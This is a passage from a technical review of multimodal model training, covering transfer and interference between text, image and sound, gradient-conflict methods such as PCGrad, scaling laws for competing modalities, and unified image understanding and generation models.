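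Chinchilla started afresh with each piece of data, so it had to pick up the regularities of an image from the 2,048 bytes in its context. Training on text seems to have given it a general ability to continue patterns, which is a different kind of transfer from knowing what photographs look like. Compression depended heavily on the model's size. A version of Chinchilla with one billion weights compressed images less well than PNG, though it still compressed speech better than FLAC. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both kinds of data.

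These figures leave out the model, which would take up 140 gigabytes. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues counted the model's size as part of the compressed file, so they used networks of at most 40 megabytes. With sound in the training data, their best network compressed speech to 48.7% of its original size, against 53.8% for FLAC. But their networks failed to beat standard compressors on modalities missing from training. This is compatible with the Chinchilla result, because the ability to pick up unfamiliar patterns from context may appear only in much larger models.

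The large models' success with sound also depended on how Delétang and colleagues prepared the recordings. They reduced each speech sample from 16 bits to eight, which removes fine detail. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, compressed these recordings to 23.1% of their original size, easily beating FLAC. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) gave the same model 16-bit recordings from the same speech collection. It compressed them only to about 61%, while FLAC reached 57%. Llama 2 compressed less than FLAC on eleven of twelve datasets of speech, music, birdsong and sound effects.

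Training on sound worked much better than transfer from text. Long and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each dataset, each with 90 million weights, about one-eightieth as many as Llama 2. These models compressed all eleven datasets with 8-bit or 16-bit sound better than Llama 2 and FLAC did, and did worse than FLAC only on 24-bit music. Transfer was uneven even among kinds of sound. A single model trained on all the datasets compressed spoken digits by a factor of 2.88, compared with 2.08 for a model trained on the digits alone, but it did worse than the separate models on eight of the twelve datasets.

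### Adding one modality to another

A general-purpose model usually learns text and images together, so the more relevant question is how much learning one helps it learn the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, measures this for text prediction, image understanding and image generation. The main network has 2.3 billion weights, with shared attention but separate feed-forward layers for text and image tokens.

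The researchers kept the data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens for another. They tested understanding with questions about images, after briefly fine-tuning the models on such questions.

| Data added | Predicting text | Understanding images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better in all four groups of tests | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Clearly better |
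| Image generation | Small changes in both directions | Small changes in both directions | – |

Learning from text improved both image understanding and image generation, and learning to understand images improved generation, but learning to generate images did little for the other two. The researchers attribute the slight harm to text prediction mainly to captions, which are written differently from ordinary web pages. The same pattern appeared when they gave the network raw pixels instead of using its standard encoder, SigLIP 2, whose earlier training on images and text might have produced some of the transfer.

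The amount of target data stayed the same in this design, but total training grew up to fivefold. No run added 200 billion extra tokens of the target's own data, so the results show that other data can help, but not that it helps as much as more target data would. Some of the gains are unsurprising, because a network trained without the text data had only captions to learn language from and would be expected to struggle with science questions about a diagram. Text also improved the prediction of images when there was no caption or prompt, which is more surprising because that task contains no language.

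The study takes this as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that text and image networks learn similar representations, but another of its experiments casts doubt on that interpretation. The researchers trained networks on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, varied the complexity of the images, and compared the results with training on text alone. Images of a single plain colour lowered perplexity on text by 0.211, while natural photographs raised it by 0.075. Meaningless text made of repeated letters also improved image prediction more than real web pages did.

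A plain blue square contains almost no information about the world that a language model could use, so the benefit must have come from something simpler than shared knowledge, perhaps an effect on how training proceeded. It did not come from processing more tokens, because the baseline hardly changed when the network processed the other modality without learning to predict it. The researchers conclude that joint training always brings some benefit, but that complicated data compete for the network's capacity and can cancel that benefit. This conclusion fits the measurements but doesn't explain where the benefit comes from.

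A larger test with a fixed budget gives better evidence that real text is worth including. It compared two models with 13.5 billion weights, each trained on two trillion tokens. One model's training data was 50% text, 25% understanding and 25% generation, and the other's was 70% text, 25% understanding and 5% generation. The model with more text scored 43.1% on questions about images, against 41.4% for the other. It also followed prompts for new images slightly better, scoring 0.482 against 0.467, although it had seen only a fifth as much generation data. Its loss on image prediction was slightly worse, at 0.272 against 0.261.

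### Removing one concept at a time

Real photographs and captions contain too many overlapping ideas to show what passes from one ability to another. The study therefore also used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, whose colours, shapes, sizes, positions and number the researchers knew. They could, for example, remove every yellow object from the image-generation data but leave yellow objects in the captions and questions for understanding. If the network could then draw yellow objects, it must have learned about yellow from the understanding task. The researchers compared it with one network that had seen yellow in both tasks and another that had seen it in neither.

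Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding and generation in either direction. A network that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than one that had never seen yellow. Knowledge of sizes, spatial relations and counts did transfer from understanding to generation. From generation to understanding, only counting improved, and only slightly.

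The researchers next fine-tuned the networks on data that included the missing concept and measured how quickly they learned it. Networks that had already been trained to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than networks that had never been trained on it, with average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the fine-tuning period. Training on questions about a colour did not speed up learning to draw it, and for shapes it helped only slightly.

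A test that measures only immediate performance can therefore miss transfer. The network may have learned to represent a shape without learning to connect that representation to the words in a question, and it learns the connection with a little further training. This could be why generating images seemed to neither help nor hurt much in the experiments with real data, although those tests also included some fine-tuning. The synthetic scenes are far simpler than photographs, and the generation scores come from 100 prompts per concept and an automatic judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

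### Early and late joining of modalities

If text helps with images, a developer might train on text first and add images later. The study tested this with a total of one trillion training tokens. The first zero to 800 billion were text alone, and the rest were half text and half images. As the text-only phase grew longer, almost all the image results got worse, while the gains on text levelled off after about 600 billion tokens. But a longer text-only phase also meant less image data. The model with the longest phase saw 100 billion image tokens, compared with 500 billion for the model that started on images immediately, and this difference could explain much of the decline.

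The researchers removed this difference in a comparison of two models with 13.5 billion weights. One trained on text and images throughout. The other received images only after 60% of its training, but in a higher proportion, so that both models saw the same total number of image tokens. The model that saw images from the start scored 52.9% on language tests and 41.4% on questions about images, compared with 51.8% and 40.7% for the other. The model that received images later scored slightly higher on reading text and charts in images, and on one of two tests of following prompts.

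Each figure comes from a single run. In the study's smaller models, the average score on image questions varied by about a point between neighbouring data mixtures, so a gap of 0.7 points could be chance. In Liew and colleagues' experiments on the timing of fusion, models did better when they started predicting image data late, but the advantage shrank in larger models. The two studies suggest that timing matters little for large models if the amount of image data stays the same.

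Starting image training late may still change how the network uses images. The study compared models with text-only phases of different lengths after giving each the same further 200 billion tokens of mixed training. After a longer text-only phase, the models directed less attention to image tokens, and their image feed-forward layers produced weaker signals. The study calls this "vision laziness" and suggests that such models rely on what usually goes with the words. Weaker signals alone do not show that answers are worse, but they may explain errors in which a model overlooks what is plainly in a picture.

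Training each ability in a separate stage hurt performance more. The researchers trained networks on text, understanding and generation one after another, in all six orders, with the same total data as a joint run. On the image tasks, every order did worse than joint training. Mixing 12.5% of earlier data into later stages narrowed the gap only slightly, because the networks still forgot much of what they had learned.

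## When domains compete for the same weights

A network that trains on speech and text together can end up worse at both than two separate networks of the same size. This interference has two possible causes. The domains may push the weights in opposite directions during training, even though some setting of the weights would work well for all of them. Or no such setting may exist, because the network has too few weights to serve every domain well. A better training procedure could fix the first problem, but the second requires a larger network or less to learn.

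### Conflicting gradients

In joint training, each task i has its own loss and therefore its own gradient gᵢ, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The usual procedure adds the gradients to get g and moves the weights against g with a small step size λ. This lowers the loss of task i by about λ(gᵢ · g), where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for task 1 and g₂ = (−1, 1) for task 2. Training on both tasks together uses the sum of the gradients, (0, 1). A small step of size λ against this sum lowers task 2's loss by about λ, because g₂ · (0, 1) = 1, but makes no progress on task 1, because g₁ · (0, 1) = 0.

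*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a remedy called PCGrad. It treats two gradients as conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that following either one alone would harm the other task. In the example the cosine is about −0.71. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (½, ½)

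g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (½, 1½). Task 1's loss now falls by 0.5λ, and task 2's still falls by λ. The method leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. The paper reports that it reduced conflicts and substantially improved learning.

Some of the gain in this example comes from a longer step, since the new sum has a length of 1.58 and the old one has a length of 1. At equal length, task 1 would gain 0.32λ and task 2 would gain 0.63λ, so task 2 would lose about a third of its progress. A weighted sum of the original gradients also produces the same update, since 2g₁ + 1.5g₂ = (½, 1½). This is always possible with two tasks. Removing the opposing part of a gradient amounts to adding a positive multiple of the other gradient, so PCGrad only changes how much each task counts. A developer who tunes the weights of a plain sum may therefore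 get much of the benefit without any projection, and a comparison with an untuned sum would overstate PCGrad's advantage. Unlike a sum with fixed weights, PCGrad recomputes the weights at every step.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises two further objections to PCGrad. The method has no clear objective at each step, so it is hard to prove in general that training will converge. The known guarantee covers two tasks with convex losses, and it ensures only that training reaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves both tasks at once. With several tasks, PCGrad also has to project each gradient against the others in random order to work well, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right.

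PCGrad can stop at a poor solution. Suppose two tasks share a single weight w and have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², which are minimized at w = 1 and w = −1. Minimizing the sum of the losses gives w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. If training starts at w = 0.9, the two gradients point in opposite directions and PCGrad removes both, so the weight doesn't move and the losses stay at 0.01 and 3.61.

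### Too few weights

No training procedure can satisfy both tasks in this last example with only one weight. If the input identifies the task, adding a second weight lets the network use one for each task, and both losses fall to zero. In a large network the two causes overlap, because tasks are less likely to conflict when they have more weights available.

Limited capacity may explain the Atari results that Reed and colleagues report for Gato. Gato reached the average human score on 23 games, while an agent of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games reached it on 44. In the seven games where the Atari-only agent fell short, the programs that supplied its training data had also scored below the human average. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, but they kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

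The two agents differed in Atari training as well as capacity. Those 51 games supplied only 9.5% of Gato's training batches, so the specialist saw about ten times as much Atari data per training step. Gato still saw plenty, because it processed about 524 billion tokens in all, and 9.5% of that is enough for roughly 40 passes through the games' 1.26 billion tokens.

Gato's average score also rose as the model grew from 79 million weights to 364 million and then to 1.18 billion, with the same number of training tokens. But specialists usually improve with size too, so a gap between Gato and the specialists that narrows as both grow would be better evidence of a capacity limit. Sharing weights also did not harm every task equally. When stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm, Gato did about as well as an earlier agent trained only for that task.

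Models that cover many languages have a similar problem. According to Aghajanyan and colleagues, researchers observed a "curse of multilinguality" in 2019, when training on many languages lowered performance. Later work found interference in models much smaller than their training data, and less of it in larger models. A likely reason for the interference is that each language has vocabulary and grammar that the others cannot use. It can't come from differences between kinds of input, such as pixels and words, because all of this data is text.

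One way to measure the effect is to convert data in one language into an equivalent amount of data in another. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, take this idea from ATLAS, a 2025 study of multilingual scaling laws. The effective amount of data for a target m is

D_m + Σ τ_{k→m} D_k,

where D_m is the target's own data, D_k is the data from another source k, and τ is the value of one token from that source. If τ = 0.1 from Spanish to Portuguese, ten billion tokens of Spanish are worth one billion of Portuguese. If τ = −0.1, they cancel out one billion.

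### A scaling law for competition

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and data. Aghajanyan and colleagues first fitted one for each of their seven modalities. For modality j, a model with N weights and D_j training tokens has the loss

L(N, D_j) = E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D_j^β_j.

E_j is the lowest loss that could be reached with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, at a rate that depends on the modality. The exponent α is 0.37 for code but only 0.13 for images, so a tenfold increase in model size divides the second term by 2.3 for code and by 1.3 for images.

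They then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, with half of the tokens from each, and fitted this law for the average loss on modalities i and j:

L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)]/2 − C_ij + A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^β_ij.

The bracketed part is the average loss of two separate models, each with N weights and trained on its own modality. The constant C_ij is the most the loss could fall because of information the modalities share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. If C_ij is 0.20 and the competition terms add up to 0.30, joint training raises the average loss by 0.10. If a larger model with more data reduces these terms to 0.15, joint training lowers the loss by 0.05.

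Joint training therefore pays off when

C_ij > A_ij/N^α_ij + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^β_ij.

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the line where the two sides are equal the competition barrier. To find the cheapest point on it, they minimise the compute, about 6ND operations, where D is the number of training tokens. At that point, a 1% increase in N must reduce the competition terms by as much as a 1% increase in D does, because otherwise it would be cheaper to have more of one and less of the other. Hence α times the size term equals β times the data term. Since the two terms also add up to C, dropping the subscripts gives

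N = [A(α + β)/(βC)]^(1/α).

This makes the predicted size very sensitive to C. With α = 0.3, halving C makes the required model about ten times as large. If two modalities have little in common, the model needed to cross the barrier may be too expensive.

For speech and text, the law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues had fitted the law to models of at most 6.7 billion weights, so this was an extrapolation. They tested it at 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on speech, one on text and one on both. The largest joint model crossed the barrier, doing better than the separate speech and text models of the same size.

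That supports the strong form of the weights claim for one pair of modalities. But the law predicts only the average of the two losses, so a large gain on speech could hide a small loss on text. The model was also trained on only 50 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, while current models of this size train on trillions.

Competition is also visible during training. In one run of a 2.7-billion-weight model, perplexity on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps, although average perplexity over the whole dataset typically falls smoothly. Other runs also improved on one modality while another stalled. Larger models stalled less, which suggests that extra capacity reduces conflicts during training as well as improving the final result.

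### The effect of paired examples

Aghajanyan and colleagues' law depends on the amount of data in each modality but not on how much of it comes in pairs, such as a photograph with its caption. Their speech–text test used recordings without transcripts, along with separate text. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) varied the number of pairs but kept the amount of data in each modality fixed.

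They divide the information that two inputs give about an answer into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

X₁ and X₂ are the inputs and Y is the answer. R is the information about Y available from either input alone, U₁ is available only from X₁, U₂ only from X₂, and S only from both together. Ma and Narayanan call S synergy, meaning a property of the task rather than a gain from joint training.

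One of their experiments contains all four parts in equal amounts. The network receives images of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken digits. It has to report the first image digit, the second spoken digit, the third digit (which is the same in both) and the last digit of the sum of the two fourth digits. If the images show 2, 8, 5, 6 and the recording contains 1, 4, 5, 7, the answer is 2, 4, 5, 3. The 6 alone gives no information about the final 3, because the sum could end in any digit, depending on the spoken digit.

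The network learned this last digit only from paired examples, and only above a threshold of about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures to pairs, counting repeats. It therefore needed about 4,000 different pairs when trained for ten passes through the data, and about 2,900 when trained for 20. Below the threshold, it did no better than chance on the last digit. A larger network behaved similarly when judging whether a sentence about two photographs was true, though its threshold varied between runs, with a median of about 2,550 pairs.

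Unpaired data helped with the other three parts, and it helped more when the network also had enough pairs. In a test with questions about images, adding 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 with 128 pairs and by 1.20 with 4,000. The order of training also mattered, as a network given all its pairs at the start of training learned to add the digits but later lost that ability.

Ma and Narayanan's law gives each part its own term:

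L = E + A/N^α + L_R + L_U₁ + L_U₂ + L_S.

Data from either modality reduces L_R and that modality's own L_U, but only pairs reduce L_S. In the best-fitting version, L_S barely falls until the number of pairs approaches the threshold. Fitted to runs in which less than half of the data was paired, this version predicted the loss for fully paired data with an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for Aghajanyan and colleagues' law with an added term for pairing.

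That comparison overstates the advantage a little. The 3.2% comes from the best of 16 versions, which has 12 fitted constants, compared with eight for the older law. On runs with more data than those used for fitting, the errors were much closer, at 4.5% and 5.1%. Ma and Narayanan also left out the older law's competition term for data, so they did not test the full law. Their models were small, with at most 210 million weights, and learned only to classify. Still, the finding suggests another explanation when a joint model combines modalities badly. It may have seen too few pairs, in which case extra weights would not help.

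### Harm in one direction

Khandelwal and colleagues revise the law in a different way, by predicting the loss on each modality separately. They fitted their version to 268 training runs on text, images and sound, with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion weights. Leaving aside repeated data, the loss on modality m is

L_m = E_m + A_m/[N exp(c_m(1 − h_m))]^α_m + B_m/[D_m exp(Σ v_{k→m} h_k)]^β_m.

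Here h_m is the target's share of the training tokens, and h_k is the share of another modality k. The coefficient c_m describes how other data changes the number of weights effectively available to the target, and v_{k→m} describes how data from k changes the value of the target's own data. Negative values mean harm. The exponential form keeps the effective amount of data from falling below zero, which could happen if tokens were simply added and subtracted. For example, if each text token cancelled a tenth of a sound token, a trillion text tokens would turn 50 billion sound tokens into negative 50 billion.

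| Target | Weights effectively available when the target is 10% of the data | Transfer from text | Transfer from images | Transfer from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | – | −0.558 | 0.146 |
| Images | 47% | −0.583 | – | 0.130 |
| Sound | 19% | −0.102 | −0.795 | – |

The two positive values in the last column are too unstable to distinguish from zero. Images do the most harm, especially to sound, and sound loses the most capacity when it shares a network. A single number per pair of modalities, like Aghajanyan and colleagues' C_ij, can't represent this asymmetry.

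Sharing weights hurts the smaller modality more. When a model is trained on one trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, it performs on text like a text-only model with 96% of the weights and 95% of the text data. On images, it performs like an image-only model with 46% of the weights and about 59 billion tokens.

The new law also has no equivalent of C_ij, because Khandelwal and colleagues reason that with unlimited data and capacity for one modality, other modalities should make no difference to its loss. Under this law, both effects of images on text are negative, so adding images to a fixed amount of text always makes text prediction worse. Scaling up shrinks the harm towards zero but never turns it into a gain, so text has no competition barrier to cross.

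When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding and image generation separately, text helped understanding (+0.400) but hurt generation (−0.716). In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, text helped with both. The difference may be due to architecture, since that paper's network had separate feed-forward layers for text and images, while Khandelwal and colleagues' models sent every modality through the same experts.

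The law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% on three runs outside the fitted data, including one with a model of 12.6 billion weights. The exception was text loss in a text-only model that continued training on mostly images and sound. Khandelwal and colleagues caution that the coefficients depend on choices such as the tokeniser, so they are not universal constants. c_m also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of weights, because other modalities take up a share of the gradients and the routing too, and c_m can include any harm this causes.

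Without a separate correction for repeated data, the diminishing returns from repetition could be counted as interference when fitting the law. In these runs, a second pass through the same images was worth 63% of a pass through new ones, and a third pass was worth only 23%.

### Qwen's parity tests

Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, reported that joint training need not cause any loss in performance. Its model Qwen3-Omni takes in text, images, sound and video. A mixture-of-experts transformer does most of the processing. It has 30 billion weights, about three billion of which are active for each token. Images and sound first pass through separate encoders, and another network produces speech.

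To test for interference, Qwen compared a text model, a vision model and a joint model, all of this size. The joint model trained on the same text and vision data as the other two, with the same learning-rate schedule, batch sizes and number of passes through each modality. It also trained on sound and on video with sound. Qwen describes the computation as exactly matched, but this can only be true for each modality separately, since the joint model processed more data in total.

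| Test | Single-purpose model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.24 | 81.69 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.84 | 60.42 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 69.70 | 73.96 |
| Programming in several languages (MultiPL-E) | 65.75 | 64.79 |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU) | 57.22 | 59.33 |
| Reading infographics (InfoVQA) | 81.17 | 83.31 |
| Questions about everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 73.98 | 71.89 |
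| Short videos (MVBench) | 71.87 | 69.50 |
| Long videos (LVBench) | 48.61 | 51.07 |

On the 13 text tests, the joint model scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Its largest loss was 0.96 points. On the 12 tests with images or video, it scored higher on nine and lower on three, with losses of up to 2.37 points. It gained an average of 0.7 points on text and 0.5 on vision. Qwen reports no repeated runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance. It concludes that text improves vision and sound, but that neither measurably improves text.

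This is some of the best evidence for the strong form of the weights claim, because one network did about as well as two networks of the same size. But the test covers only one size, because running more would have cost too much. It also includes no model trained on sound alone, so it can't show whether the joint model matches a specialist on sound. Qwen usually starts the joint model from Qwen3, a trained text model. If the tested model started that way too, the result shows that adding modalities need not damage existing language skills, which is easier than learning everything together from the start.

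Parity on these tests may also be compatible with Khandelwal and colleagues' law. About a quarter of the data in Qwen3-Omni's main training stage was text. At that share, their coefficients would leave text with 71% of the weights, which would raise the loss due to finite model size by about 12%. Interference from images would raise the loss due to finite data by about 8%. Both losses are already small in a large, well-trained model, so the increases might not show up in test scores. These estimates are rough because Qwen's encoders and training data differ from those used to fit the law.

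The finished models show larger gaps. After further training to follow instructions, Qwen3-Omni scored below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11 text tests. It scored 76.0 against 90.0 on logic puzzles and 80.6 against 86.0 on creative writing, though it did better on competition mathematics, with 65.0 against 61.3. The version that reasons at length before answering scored below its counterpart on 11 of 12 tests, including 73.7 against 85.0 on the same mathematics problems. Qwen calls these abilities "on par". A user would notice these gaps, but they may come from different training recipes as well as from interference, because the later training was not matched.

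The successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, has hundreds of billions of weights. Qwen (2026) again claims no degradation, but it compares finished models and doesn't repeat the matched experiment. The largest version scored lower than Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 12 of 14 text tests, usually by one to three points and by five on one test of long documents. It also scored lower on 15 of 24 still-image tests and higher on eight. It scored higher on all six video tests, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and Qwen attributes this improvement to learning from video and sound together.

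Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct already handles images, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of adding sound. The joint model's scores also don't show what joint training would achieve alone, because Qwen trained separate versions of the base model for areas such as text, vision and sound, and used their outputs to train the joint model.

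## Understanding and generating images in one network

Researchers use the term "unified model" for a network that both answers questions about images and generates new ones. Combining these tasks is a hard test of shared weights because they require different levels of detail. A network can discard the weave of the fabric and the position of every whisker when it identifies a cat on a sofa, but it has to supply those details when it draws one.

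One hypothesis is that learning to generate images should help a network understand them, and vice versa. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on this idea, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." A network that can draw a bicycle has to represent how the pedals connect to the chain, which should help it answer questions about bicycles. A network that understands "the cup behind the vase" should put the cup in the right place when it draws the scene.

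*Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicted the opposite, that using a single representation for both tasks would usually hurt understanding. Understanding needs a compact description of what an image contains, while generation needs texture and exact layout, so a shared representation has to compromise.

### Two ways to separate the tasks

The Janus paper tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. When one image encoder served both tasks, adding generation to the training lowered the average score on four tests of understanding from 58.6 to 54.2. When each task had its own encoder, the average was 62.5 without generation and 62.7 with it, although both tasks still shared the whole transformer. The conflict therefore seemed to come mostly from sharing an encoder. However, the model with the shared encoder produced more realistic pictures, perhaps because that encoder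 was larger.

*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) keeps this design and scales it up to 7 billion weights. To understand an image, the model uses a SigLIP encoder. To generate one, it predicts image codes, as Chameleon does, choosing from a codebook of 16,384 entries. The same transformer handles both tasks, with a separate output layer for image codes.

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAGEL, which also separates the weights inside the transformer. It starts from the text model Qwen2.5 and adds a copy of all its trainable weights. The original weights process text and the output of a SigLIP 2 encoder, while the copy processes only the compressed image patches used for generation. In every layer, tokens processed by one set of weights can attend to tokens processed by the other. BAGEL has 14 billion weights, of which 7 billion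 are active for any one token.

In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues compared this full copy with a fully shared transformer and with one that duplicated only the feed-forward layers. The full copy had the lowest loss, and its advantage was largest on generation. All three designs used the same computation per token, but the full copy had about twice as many weights as the shared transformer, so the extra capacity may explain part of its advantage.

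### Unified models and the models they came from

Wen and colleagues compared unified models with understanding-only models on 3,000 questions about images. Where possible, each unified model's baseline was the understanding-only model its developers had built it from. In the main comparison, 17 unified models answered without generating an image first, and 13 of them scored below their baselines. MammothModa2, for example, scored 30.0%, while its baseline, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 37.8%.

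The main exceptions were spatial questions and some visual illusions. On 500 questions about positions, measurements and motion, 10 of the 17 models beat their baselines. BAGEL scored 28.4%, compared with 25.4% for its baseline. Drawing a picture before answering usually lowered scores, but it helped some models with puzzles that require tracking a changing state. BAGEL's accuracy on mazes rose from 2% to 28%, while Ovis-U1's accuracy on sliding puzzles fell from 33% to 1%. The method's success therefore depends on whether a model can draw the intermediate steps correctly.

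Wen and colleagues attribute the overall decline to interference between the two objectives. They reject forgetting as an explanation because the unified models also trained on large amounts of image-understanding data. But that data may have been worse than what the original developers used, and the comparison can't separate any effect of worse data from the effect of learning to generate images.

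Some models were also not compared with their own predecessors. BAGEL was developed from a text model, so it had no understanding-only predecessor that could process images, and Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision instead. None of the four models with overall gains (BAGEL, Janus-Pro, AIA and MMaDA) seems to have had an exact understanding-only predecessor that could process images. Some of the losses also come from comparisons with substitute baselines.

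Small differences in score mean little on this benchmark. Four of the unified models kept their predecessor's weights frozen, so they should have matched its score exactly when answering directly. They scored 0.5 to 1.7 points lower, which Wen and colleagues attribute to details such as image processing and numerical precision. Other figures look doubtful. MammothModa2 got no geometry questions right, while its predecessor got 39% right, possibly because of a problem with the format of MammothModa2's answers. JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical scores in all seven categories, so at least one set is probably wrong. The benchmark is good evidence that today's unified models are not generally better at understanding, but weak evidence that learning to generate images made them worse.

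### Joint training on raw pixels

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Every model started from the same text model, Qwen3-1.7B, and used raw pixels for input and output, so no pretrained image encoder could affect the result. Some models trained on one task and others on both. The joint models saw as many examples of each task as the single-task models did.

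The experiments compared three designs. The first, a dense model, sent all tokens through the same weights. The second kept the language model for text and used new, randomly initialized weights for all image tokens. The third used separate weights only for images the model was generating, and processed images it had to understand with the language model's weights. In the table, each "one task" row combines the results of an understanding-only model and a generation-only model.

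| Design | Training | General questions | Reading text and charts | Spatial and visual detail | Following prompts | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One task | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Dense | Both | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Separate weights for all images | One task | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Separate weights for all images | Both | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
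| Separate weights for generated images | Both | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

Training the dense model jointly on understanding and generation slightly improved its understanding but made its pictures less appealing. In a model with separate weights for all images, joint training improved generation but harmed understanding. Wu, Diao and colleagues suggest that the dense model's weights favour understanding because they were already trained on language, while generation dominates image weights trained from scratch.

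The losing task still improved the network's internal representations. In the dense model, learning to generate images improved the features used for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. In the model with separate image weights, learning to understand images brought the representations of generated images closer to those of their captions.

The third design largely avoided the trade-off. Its joint version scored higher in all three categories than the dense understanding-only model, which is a natural baseline because the third design works just like the dense model when it only has to understand images. But a fifth of the joint version's training mixture was an additional task, reconstructing partly hidden images, which may explain some of the improvement.

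Wu, Diao and colleagues then used this design to test tasks that rely on the same knowledge. Vector graphics are a clear example, because a short program describes each picture. One task was to write the program for an icon, and the other was to draw the icon from its program. Training on both tasks raised the score for writing programs from 80.6 to 81.7 and for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. Both tasks used the same 359,000 pairs of icons and programs, so the improvement can't have come from seeing additional icons.

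Joint training also improved both understanding and generation of 3D scenes. The average score on nine tests of spatial understanding rose from 57.2 to 59.0, and the model became better at drawing a scene from a new viewpoint. But the generation data here included extra scenes, which might have helped even without a drawing task.

An experiment on geometry problems separated the effect of drawing from the effect of the extra training data. One model learned to draw and edit diagrams, while another learned to describe the same diagrams and edits in words. On the Geometry3K test, accuracy was 59.9% without the extra data, 63.6% with descriptions and 65.4% with drawing, so descriptions alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Drawing beat description on three of four tests.

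The study also bears on the system claim. For image edits that require reasoning, Wu, Diao and colleagues compared a single model with a pair in which the first model wrote an explicit instruction and the second carried it out. All three models started from the same trained weights. The single model scored 18.9% to the pair's 16.7% on one benchmark, and 68.3 to 66.5 on another. The pair was a reasonably strong pipeline, because its second model could also see the original image and request.

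### Teaching a concept through one task

When a model trains on both tasks at once, researchers can't easily tell whether it transferred knowledge between them or learned separately from each task's data. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, avoided this problem by teaching BAGEL new objects through only one task. They rendered 56 3D objects from many angles and gave each an invented name. They trained BAGEL either to draw an object from its name or to name it from a picture, then tested it on the other task.

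Knowledge passed in both directions between drawing and naming. After learning to draw the objects, BAGEL picked the right name from four options 52% of the time, up from 24% before training. After learning to name them, it drew recognisable versions 36% of the time, up from 4%. Learning to draw improved naming 36% as much as direct training on naming did, and learning to name improved drawing 54% as much as direct training on drawing did. The difference between these last two percentages could be due to chance.

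The knowledge that transferred between the tasks differed more clearly. Qiu and colleagues repeated the naming test without showing BAGEL any options, by measuring which of eight names it assigned the highest probability. A model trained to name the objects was right 94% of the time, while one trained to draw them was right 14% of the time, no better than before training. The model trained to draw could match a name to a picture but couldn't produce the name. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes related findings of "modal aphasia", in which a model reproduces an image accurately but cannot reliably recall it in words.

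Qiu and colleagues next asked where in the network a new concept has to enter. BAGEL has 28 layers, and its understanding weights process an object's name in both tasks. The researchers averaged the internal vectors that pictures of the object produced at a chosen layer. Then, without changing any weights, they rotated the name's vector at that layer towards this average and asked BAGEL to draw the object.

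| Where the edit entered | Recognisable drawings |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 32% |
| Layer 7 | 58% |
| Layer 10 | 37% |
| Layer 14 | 4% |
| No edit | 4% |

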